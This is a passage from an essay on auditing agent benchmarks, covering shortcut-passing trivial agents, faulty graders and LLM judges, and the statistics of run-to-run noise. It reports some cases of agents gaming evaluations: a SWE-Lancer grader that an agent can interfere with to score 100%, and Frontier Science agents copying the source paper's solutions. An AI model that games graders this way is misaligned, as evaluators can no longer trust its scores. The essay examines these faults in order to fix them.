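A few companies have compared simulations with A/B tests, live experiments that randomly give customers different versions of a service. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the example closest to τ-bench, describes how the bank Nubank used simulated conversations to guide changes to its customer-service agents. Live tests then confirmed that the changes brought benefits. This is good evidence that an imperfect simulator can help developers find improvements. But live tests of the chosen changes can't show how many good ideas the simulator led developers to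 reject.

Other studies simulate online shoppers reacting to products or pages. *UserArena* (2026) compares simulators' predictions with the results of one live test of two ways to rank products. The most accurate simulator, OPTD, predicted 71% of the real change in how often people clicked. Five others predicted between 0.4% and 30% of it, while two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, overestimated it. A single live test can't show whether OPTD would also be the most accurate in another test.

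Simulated users can also be compared with real ones on a larger scale. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) covers 55 past experiments on a food-recommendation platform, and its simulator's estimates of how many pages people visited tracked the real results better than rival simulators' estimates did. *SimGym* (2026) uses 50 online shops and checks whether simulated shoppers respond to a redesign in the same direction as real ones, and whether the sizes of the responses correlate. A customer-service benchmark could make the same comparison using past changes to an agent.

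None of these studies compares agents' scores on a public benchmark such as τ-bench or SOTOPIA with the same agents' results in actual use, so they cannot show how much of a 10-point lead on τ-bench would remain with real customers.

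## Do the tasks and graders reward the right thing?

The customers in τ-bench sometimes ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and refuses. The database should then end up unchanged, and these tasks don't require the agent to tell the customer anything in particular, so an agent that never replies also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that doing nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

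This violates task validity because an agent with no knowledge of ticket rules can pass. It also violates outcome validity because the grader records a success even though the customer never got an answer.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found the fault while applying their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in 2025. They began with the benchmarks that eight large AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, added some that had won academic awards, and studied 17 that test agents. The items on the checklist come from good practice in those benchmarks, published reports of faults, fields such as software testing, and the researchers' own experience of building benchmarks. There are 43 items in three parts:

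- **Task validity (10 items)** covers the set-up. For example, the tools should work, the agent should have no access to the answers, and a reference solution should show that each task is possible.
- **Outcome validity (20 items)** depends on the grading method. A grader that searches for text should handle negations and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. An LLM judge needs evidence of its accuracy. A grader that checks the final state should accept every correct state and no trivial one.
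- **Reporting (13 items)** includes known flaws, statistical uncertainty, and the results of people and trivial agents.

The researchers then assessed ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Main fault in the tasks or grading |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Tests accept wrong fixes on about 5% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | An agent can interfere with the grading and score 100% |
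| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Tests miss errors, which overstates correctness by 31 points |
| BIRD | Database queries | Some reference answers are wrong |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | None found |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | Versions of important tools not specified |
| GAIA | General assistance | Tool versions and access limits not specified |
| τ-bench | Customer service | Doing nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
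| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Grading errors overstate scores by up to 5.2 points |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks |

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts treat a missing version number the same as a grader that an agent can defeat completely. They also depend on how each fault is classified. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as their main example of poor task validity, but in their detailed scores it passes all ten task-validity items and loses points only for outcome validity and reporting.

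They conclude that such faults can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms. In the extreme case, SWE-Lancer, an agent could get a perfect score without solving a single task. This is the fault's largest possible effect, and it doesn't mean that any developer's published score was wrong by that much. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, the broken browser tasks made one agent's success rate on that part of the test 28 points too low.

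### What could a score of 50% mean?

The 38% for τ-bench is likewise what a trivial agent scores, which is different from the amount by which other agents' scores are too high. The airline set has 50 tasks, and doing nothing passes 19 of them. Suppose that an agent scores 50%, or 25 tasks. Let *a* be the share of the 19 tasks that it passes, and *b* its share of the other 31, which require it to do something. Then

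0.50 = 0.38a + 0.62b

If the agent passes all 19, then *b* is (0.50 − 0.38)/0.62 = 0.19, so it completed only 6 of the 31 tasks that required action. An agent that often gives up before changing anything could get this result. If the agent is equally good at both kinds of task, *b* is 0.50. If it grants every forbidden request, it fails all 19 and must have completed 25 of the other 31 tasks, or 81%.

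Reporting *a* and *b* separately would be much more informative than subtracting 38 points from every score, which would penalise an agent that checked the ticket and correctly refused. Under the checklist, developers should also publish the score of a trivial agent so that readers can see the problem. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had done something like this, by reporting the results of a search engine.

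A trivial agent can also pass tasks that require certain words in the reply. Zhu and colleagues tested a second such agent, which sends the customer all the data it has. It passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few more tasks check only whether the reply contains a particular piece of text.

### The judge that accepted a wrong sum

An LLM judge could check whether a refusal made sense, but LLM judges also make mistakes. In one WebArena task, an agent had to work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which adds up to 53, and the judge marked this as correct.

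*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the checklist, uses this case to show that a judge can fail at simple arithmetic. The agent gave no total, so the judge had to add the two numbers and compare the sum with the correct answer. The judge may have accepted the reply because it had the right form. The same judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", so an agent that does nothing can pass some WebArena tasks too.

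Zhu and colleagues say in their main text that WebArena's developers had not validated the judge, but in their appendix they credit the developers with measuring its accuracy. Even a high average accuracy would not rule out errors like this one, because a judge can grade nearly every answer correctly and still misjudge the plausible but wrong answers that capable agents tend to produce.

### Which faults have developers repaired?

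Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. Its grader had counted some attacks as successful without evidence that they worked, and one task had an unintended shortcut. They report that the repairs reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

τ-bench has had several rounds of repair. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, part of a university leaderboard for agents, warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults. The Princeton HAL page for a cleaned version describes the 26 tasks that remain. The leaderboard's maintainers removed tasks with wrong answer keys, answers that broke the airline's own policy, ambiguous instructions, and dates in the past that made the request impossible.

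In March 2026, Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, announced a new version, τ³-bench. Sierra also corrected the airline, retail and telecom tasks, drawing on an audit by Amazon and suggestions from Anthropic and others. Some corrections changed the expected actions in the answer key. This makes the benchmark fairer, but it doesn't necessarily stop an agent that does nothing from passing, because the correct answer to a request for a forbidden refund can be to make no refund. An evaluator who uses a repaired version should still run such an agent and report its score.

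Grading by the database also affects which mistakes lower an agent's score. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared steps that change the database with steps that do not. Each additional deviation in a step that changed the database reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Because the grader compares databases, one would expect a large effect, and an agent that makes the right booking can be rude or misleading and still pass.

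### Is a shortcut a problem if no agent takes it?

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues define protocol validity as the requirement that an agent can earn the score only by having the intended ability. The protocol is the whole measurement process, including what the agent can see and change, the feedback it gets, and how the grader turns its work into a score. They separate three questions: whether the protocol left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result.

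One of the 15 benchmarks in the study is AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks such as writing a fast sorting program or training a very small neural network. Shao and colleagues found a fault that could affect the score in 24 of its 36 tasks. In 11 tasks the fault was in the grading procedure, in 8 the agent could access information it was not supposed to have, in 4 the solution was already public, and in 1 the test data were too predictable.

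An agent could pass up to two thirds of AutoLab's tasks without the ability they are meant to test. The true number may be slightly lower, since one of the reported faults could force a score of zero however good the agent's work was. The paper's abstract describes the 24 tasks as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", which is too strong because several agents did the exposed tasks properly. In the sorting task, for example, the agent wrote a real sorting program although it could have avoided most of the work.

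Shao and colleagues argue that this good behaviour doesn't make the benchmark valid, because it is a fact about particular agents, and a later agent may be better at finding shortcuts or more willing to take them. This seems right about the benchmark. A particular score can still be good evidence if the transcript shows that the agent did the work, but someone then has to check the transcripts of every new agent, whereas the benchmark needs to be repaired only once.

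Agents do take shortcuts on some benchmarks. In Frontier Science, which asks research questions, Shao and colleagues found misleading scores in 331 of 494 successful runs, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. They used GPT-5.5 to classify the runs. When checked against human labels on 53 runs, it correctly flagged 29 of the 38 with misleading scores and wrongly flagged 2 others. Another benchmark gave an agent full marks for an empty file when the task was to summarise a book chapter. The agent had simply stopped, with no strategy for cheating, and the benchmark's fault is very similar to τ-bench's.

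The 15 benchmarks are mainly about research, software and computer use. It is harder to say what counts as a shortcut in a social task. A buyer who gets the antique chair for $80 by pretending to have another offer may be using the intended skill or avoiding it, depending on whether the benchmark's makers regard bluffing as part of good negotiation. The makers have to decide this before anyone can audit the task.

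### Can a language model find the faults?

Checking tasks by hand takes experts a lot of time, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto Benchmark Audit, a system in which one agent collects a task's instructions, files and tests, and a second looks for faults and cites its evidence. A fault is major if even an expert could not tell from the instructions what would pass, or if the tests are badly wrong.

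The system, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the auditor, examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major faults in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Mathematics benchmarks had the lowest rate of major faults (13.2%) and safety benchmarks the highest (42.2%). About half of the problems in the safety benchmarks were in the grading, including unreliable LLM judges.

The auditor also makes mistakes, so the overall share of tasks with major faults, 25.7%, is only a rough estimate. Experts checked 56 of its major findings by hand and judged 73% to be correct, or 91% if partly correct findings count. If 73% held for every benchmark, the share would fall to about 19%. But the auditor also missed 7 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for agents that work by typing commands, had independently identified.

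The auditor found major faults in 60 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified, even though it is a corrected version of OSWorld. It found none in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, which is encouraging for customer-service tests. It also flagged 11 of 18 tasks in a benchmark listed only as "concordia", which may or may not be the set of mixed-motive scenarios used in the Concordia Contest.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* that their automated system, BenchGuard, can audit 50 complex biology tasks for less than $15. It also found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, although annotators and subject experts had already reviewed the tasks several times. In one case, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another.

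Neither system is designed for the social benchmarks that most need checking. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues leave out benchmarks with subjective grading, and Tu and colleagues leave out open-ended conversation. An auditor can check a data file's name against the solution, but it has no reference for judging whether a buyer was polite enough or whether a compromise deserved a 5 or an 8.

### Goals that cannot both be met

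Social tasks also have faults that a software test would not. In the chair scenario, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants to get $90, so at least one of them must fall short. Suppose that a judge gives each side 10 points for reaching its own goal, 0 for conceding the other side's goal, and a proportional score in between. At a price of *p* dollars, the scores are

buyer = 90 − p, seller = p − 80

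The buyer's and seller's scores always add up to 10. At $85 each side gets 5, and at $82 the buyer gets 8 and the seller 2. If a model plays both sides and the evaluator averages their scores, the result is 5 for any price between $80 and $90. A good negotiator and a poor one would therefore get the same score, as long as they reached a deal in that range. An average of 7 would have to come from a generous judge or from something other than the price, such as the seller offering free delivery.

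The average of both sides' scores does not measure bargaining skill, but the scenario can still be useful if the evaluator scores only the buyer and always uses the same seller.

### Scenarios that reward agreeing to anything

An agent that says nothing passes τ-bench tasks where the right answer is to refuse. In many negotiation tests the right answer is to accept, so the equivalent trivial agent agrees to whatever its partner proposes. If a benchmark's score is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, and a deal is possible in all of them, this agent scores 100%.

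Suppose that in 30 of the 100 negotiations no price is acceptable to both sides, and that the grader counts a deal in any of those 30 as a failure, as Zhang and colleagues do in TERMS-Bench. The agent that always agrees scores 70%, and one that always walks away scores 30%. A real negotiator's score means little unless it is well above 70%. If half the negotiations had no acceptable price, both trivial agents would score 50%.

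A test that always rewards agreement would count agreeableness as a skill. This is a particular problem for language models because many of them tend to be agreeable. In SOCIALEVAL's branching stories, models preferred friendly options even when these led to failure. In negotiation tasks, it helps to score the price as well as whether a deal was reached, since a buyer that accepts the first offer will usually pay too much.

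### Games that the model has read about

Models' training data probably includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including which move textbooks recommend, so a good score may reflect memorization rather than reasoning. One way to test this is to change the description of the game while keeping the payoffs the same.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) contains two descriptions of the same ten-round game. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The standard description names the Prisoner's Dilemma and offers a choice between cooperating and defecting. The moral description leaves out the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person "for personal gain". *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without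 Robustness Audits* (2026) compares the standard and moral wordings with a third that emphasises risk, and tests each pair for differences in cooperation and earnings.

Some models are much more sensitive to such changes than others. *Framing the Game* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari, in which the context of a game strongly affected GPT-3.5's choices. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, but it often reduced different games to two simple types. Both models are old, so these results are a poor guide to how current ones behave.

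Sensitivity to wording is also not always a fault. *Framing the Game* notes that context affects how people, too, play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Calling a move "exploiting" someone adds moral information, and an agent that then cooperates more may have understood the situation better. This sensitivity is still a problem for a benchmark that reports a single cooperation score from one wording, because another wording might have produced a different ranking.

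Neutral labels test memory more cleanly because they add no moral information. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a version in which the player chooses yellow or blue, so that a model is less likely to recognise the game. If a model plays well with the usual labels but badly with colours, it was probably relying on text about the game in its training data.

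An evaluator could also keep the familiar wording and change the payoffs. Suppose the reward for mutual cooperation in a single round rises from 3 points to 6. Defecting is now the worse reply to a partner who cooperates, since it earns 5 points instead of 6, but it is still the better reply to a partner who defects, since it earns 1 instead of 0. An agent that reasons from the payoffs should now cooperate if it expects its partner to, while one that has only memorised the textbook answer will continue to defect.

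*Framing the Game* generates its scenarios automatically, so a model can't have memorised the exact text, but it may still recognise a familiar set of payoffs in a new story.

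## Would the same evaluation give the same score again?

Running the same agent twice usually gives two different scores, even with the same benchmark, harness, partners and grader. The largest direct test of this, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), used single agents that fix software bugs, so it is only indirect evidence about negotiation or teamwork. It tested three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all.

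The best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with the simpler harness, but single runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Most papers report a single run, so a new method that seems to gain 2 or 3 points may not be an improvement.

The gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better summary. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Chance could easily produce this much variation. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. The observed standard deviations are lower because agents nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others.

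By the same reasoning, smaller benchmarks are noisier. τ-bench's original airline set has 50 tasks. If they were as unpredictable as the coding tasks, the standard deviation would be 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7 points.

### Why temperature 0 does not help

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so repeated runs should in theory be identical. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points, no lower than at the usual settings.

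Part of the reason is that computers round decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that choice.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

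Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's performance. DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chose that setting for reproducibility would have measured a much weaker agent and still had a noisy score.

The coding study tested older open models working alone. In a negotiation, a different sentence from the buyer also changes what the seller says next, and the seller's model adds its own randomness. This should increase the variation, but the study can't show by how much.

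### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. Suppose that an agent attempts each of *N* tasks *m* times and succeeds cᵢ times on task *i*. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, then

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

Pass@*k* estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* estimates the chance that all *k* do. Suppose a customer-service agent succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts at every task. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, both fail in 10 and both succeed in another 10, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/45 = 0.78 and pass^2 is 10/45 = 0.22. A second agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest scores 0.50 on both measures. Either agent would have a single-run success rate of about 50%.

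With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If it had a 34.4% chance of solving every task on each attempt, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. Its results on a given task are therefore much more consistent than they would be under that assumption, but the share of tasks it solved all five times is still less than half its pass@1.

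The pass@k measure makes sense when something, such as a set of software tests, can identify the successful attempt. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is more informative when the agent can't start again, as in a negotiation where it has insulted the seller, or when it must succeed nearly every time, as when a company gets the same request from thousands of customers.

An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed 1 every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

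### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose two agents each complete a benchmark *n* times, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs. Each average has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The usual standard is to accept a difference only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when the agents are equally good. An evaluator who also wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ needs δ to be a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold:

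δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for *n* gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs per agent (15.68 × 2.25/4 = 8.8). Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs per agent, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. On a 500-task benchmark, comparing two agents at that level would take 36,000 task attempts. On a 50-task benchmark with σ = 4.7, even a 2-point gain would take about 88 runs per agent to detect.

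These numbers are only as accurate as the estimate of σ. If a standard deviation of 1.5 comes from ten runs, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.0 to 2.7, so detecting a 2-point gain could take from about 5 to 30 runs.

More importantly, the calculation applies only to the tasks in the benchmark. Running the same 500 tasks 36 times can show which agent is better at those tasks, but not which would be better at 500 others.

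### Variation between tasks and between runs

The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in an agent's results into a part between tasks and a part between runs of the same task:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on a given task but different results on different tasks, and 0 if the tasks are all equally hard for the agent and results vary only between runs.

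In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the ICC to agents that use tools to answer questions. They ran most agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a general-assistance test with three difficulty levels, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires searching several documents. The table shows some of the results. The variance between runs follows from the published variance between questions and the ICC.

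| Agent and test | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance between runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.04 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5, GAIA level 3 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.09 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4o, FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.06 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.09 | 0.496 |

In the table, GPT-4o's results on GAIA's hardest questions varied less from run to run than GPT-5's, because GPT-4o nearly always failed. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent, but GPT-4o was if consistency means getting the same result each time. GPT-4o's ICC was low because of range restriction, as with the LLM judges: nearly all the questions were too hard for it, so its scores varied little between questions.

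They also recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. This doesn't follow, because whether a gain is real depends on its size relative to its standard error. An agent that goes from failing every task to passing each one half the time has clearly improved, although its results have become less predictable.

The ICC is also hard to estimate from a few runs. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, the estimate was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. The likely cause is the formula for the variance between questions, which uses each question's average score without subtracting the noise left in that average. Studies that use this formula with two or three runs will overstate the ICC.

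The division of variance is more useful for planning. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nT)

For a fixed total number of runs, using more tasks with fewer runs of each always lowers the standard error, because the part that comes from differences between tasks shrinks as tasks are added, while the rest depends only on the total number of runs. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

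This assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger set that the evaluator cares about. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes work for NIST, the US standards agency, that treats accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it as two separate quantities. Differences between tasks are not a source of error when measuring accuracy on the benchmark itself.

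### Dividing the error among scenarios, partners and runs

Social benchmarks also vary in their partners. Suppose that an episode's score is the agent's average plus an effect of the scenario, an effect of the partner, and a remainder that includes chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, let the variances of these three parts be 0.04, 0.01 and 0.15. With *S* scenarios, *P* partners and *E* episodes, the standard error of the average score is

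SE = √(0.04/S + 0.01/P + 0.15/E)

| Scenarios | Partners | Runs of each pairing | Episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 10 | 500 | 0.105 |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.104 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.102 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 500 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 500 | 0.046 |

The variance between partners is the smallest of the three, but it accounts for 90% of the squared error in the first row. A tough partner lowers all 500 scores, so averaging over more episodes doesn't remove the effect. Running ten times as many episodes with the same partner barely changes the standard error, while spreading the original 500 episodes across five partners nearly halves it.

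The calculation depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes a crossed design, in which every partner plays every scenario equally often, and additive effects, so that no partner is especially tough in particular scenarios. It also assumes that the partners are a random sample from a wider pool. Five versions of one developer's model, for example, might bargain in much the same way, and would then reduce the error much less than the table suggests.

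If the evaluator cares only about the partners in the test, such as the five seller agents in a particular marketplace, the partner term drops out and the standard error is 0.033. That figure is valid for those partners, but it doesn't cover how the agent would do with a sixth seller.

This approach comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates it with simulated ratings of how appropriately students write requests in English. Three language models each rate 120 requests five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. The reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 when the other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Five runs with one model and one wording raise it to 0.78, while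 four ratings, from two models with two wordings each, raise it to 0.88.

In Kishore's simulation, the largest source of error is an interaction, because the models rank the requests differently. The numbers are invented, so they can't show how large such interactions are in practice. But the partner table leaves interactions out, and they are probably common in social tests. For example, the Qwen agent in Huynh and colleagues' shared-pool game did more damage to some groups than to others.

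Interactions between agent and partner matter most when an evaluator compares two agents. If both agents face the same partners, a partner that is tough on everyone lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect the difference. But a partner that happens to suit one agent still biases the comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges, noting that only more judges, not more test items, can reduce the error from a judge that favours one system.

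Most benchmarks have too few partners to estimate these variances. Kishore's example has only three models, so the 95% confidence interval for the variance in their severity runs from 0.020 to 4.136.

### What happens when agents work together

TeamBench, which tests teams with separate planner, executor and verifier roles, provides some of the clearest evidence of unstable rankings. Kim and colleagues ran 27 teams, each a different combination of models, on 25 tasks with three seeds. The rank correlation between seeds was only 0.09 to 0.28, and the outcome changed between seeds in 28.9% of team-task pairs.

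Each seed also generates new task files, with different configuration values or bug locations, so runs with different seeds don't repeat exactly the same evaluation. Leaderboard readers would still expect the best team to stay near the top when only these details change.

The 28.9% also gives a rough idea of how much of the ranking is luck. If a team has probability *p* of passing a task, the chance that three independent attempts don't all have the same outcome is 3p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) is therefore a third of 28.9%, or about 0.096. Over 75 runs, chance alone would give a team's pass rate a standard deviation of √(0.096/75), or 3.6 points. The 27 published pass rates have a standard deviation of about 4.0 points, so 27 equally good teams could have produced nearly as much spread.

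The top team, with a planner from Google and an executor and verifier from Anthropic, passed 26.7% of its runs, and the all-Anthropic team passed 22.7%. This 4-point lead is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, and picking the best of 27 teams favours lucky results. Kim and colleagues accept that the exact ranks are unreliable and focus on averages for each role, each pooling nine teams.

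In a supply chain, small differences can grow as they pass from one agent to the next. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) has four copies of a model play a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, each ordering from the next. It divides the variance of a company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio of 10 means that orders vary far more than demand. The table shows two runs of GPT-6 Luna with identical settings and customer demand, in games where a fire stops the supplier's production.

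| Demand sequence | Retailer, run 1 | Retailer, run 2 | Supplier, run 1 | Supplier, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

The retailer's ratio changed little between runs, but the supplier's changed by a factor of up to 17. In the second run, the fire seemed to make the factory's ratio about six times as large. In the first, it made hardly any difference, although failed calls to the model affected some of the games without a fire. In both runs, the agents' orders varied more than customer demand. This is a small pilot with cheap models, and a ratio of variances over 12 rounds is a noisy measure, so other multi-agent scores may vary much less between runs.

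Failed calls also make scores less repeatable. In the first round of tests, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions failed for technical reasons, mostly because the software cut off its output. The harness recorded each failure as an order of zero. A rerun on a day with fewer failures would have given a different score even if the agent had made the same choices. Amar now counts failed calls separately.

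Noise can also make an agent look useful or harmful when it had no effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a team of agents that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that act only after the ranking is complete. Ranking accuracy on 624 patients still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, only because the earlier agents had run again. Studies that remove a planner or verifier and report a change of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be measuring the same kind of noise.

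Some tests with several models are more stable. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which uses both a simulated user and an LLM judge, repeated whole conversations three times with two agents. Their success rates had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.7 points. Repeating just the judging gave similar figures. The ranking never changed, but with only two agents it had few opportunities to do so.

### Why turns and players are not separate observations

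A negotiation over the antique chair may have 20 turns, but these are not 20 independent tests of the buyer. If the buyer opens too high, every later offer starts from a bad position. Suppose that an evaluator scores 20 turns in each of 100 conversations, and that scores from the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number of observations is

2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 299

A standard error based on 2,000 observations would be about 2.6 times too small.

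Repeated answers to one question have the same problem. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that treats every answer as independent. For GPT-5's 3,200 answers on FRAMES, it would produce a 95% margin of error of ±1.5 points. They report ±8.5 points, which is much more plausible because the answers cover only 50 different questions.

The results of players in the same game also depend on one another. In the shared-pool game, all six players succeed or fail together, so treating their results as six independent observations makes the standard error too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. In a two-player game with no ties, one player's result determines the other's, so the second adds no information. The 15,501 pairs of players that He and colleagues used to check their LLM judge came from at most 4,588 episodes, so they amount to fewer than 15,501 independent observations.

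One solution is to calculate a single score for each episode. Another is to use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group of results. If several episodes share a scenario, they form one group. *MARO* (2026) follows Miller's (2024) advice to use clustered standard errors and to compare systems question by question.

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly an agent's successive choices depend on each other. It has agents take ten psychology experiments in a web browser, including repeated games and moral dilemmas, and tests whether their choices show patterns common in people, such as cooperating after a partner has cooperated. An agent can see its earlier actions and often settles into repeating them.

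If ρ is the correlation between one result and the next, an approximate effective number of trials is

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

In most of the tests ρ was near zero, but in one in ten it was 0.75 or more. At 0.75, 50 trials give only about as much information as 7 independent ones. Fernandez and colleagues also resampled whole blocks of neighbouring trials, which preserves the dependence within each block. This changed 5.5% of the grades but not the ranking of the models.

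### Behavioural tests with too few trials

Fernandez and colleagues ran each of four models ten times on each experiment. Of the 139 model-pattern combinations they could test, 60 passed in some sessions and failed in others. For those 60, a researcher who ran only one session could have reported either result.

Some of these tests had too few trials to give a clear answer. In one moral dilemma, people choose to spare pedestrians who are crossing legally about 68% of the time. Detecting a preference of this size with 80% probability takes about 50 trials, but each session has six. With six trials, an agent reaches statistical significance only if it spares the legal crossers every time, because at least five out of six happens by chance in 11% of cases. An agent with exactly the human preference would do this in about 10% of sessions (0.68⁶) and fail the test in the rest.

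The models passed this test in 3 of the 17 sessions with enough data, which is compatible with a preference as strong as the human one. Fernandez and colleagues removed a similar test with only four trials because random choice would produce a perfect result 6% of the time, so no result could reach the 5% threshold. Pooling one model's ten sessions on the six-trial test would give up to 60 trials, enough to detect a preference as strong as the human one.

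## What must an evaluation do and report before its score can be trusted?

Readers can't judge a score unless they know how the evaluator produced it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because when Bjarnason and colleagues studied this benchmark, the best and worst of ten runs never differed by more than six points. The two reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had a new version label by then. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon reading and still didn't know which number to cite.

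### What benchmark papers disclose

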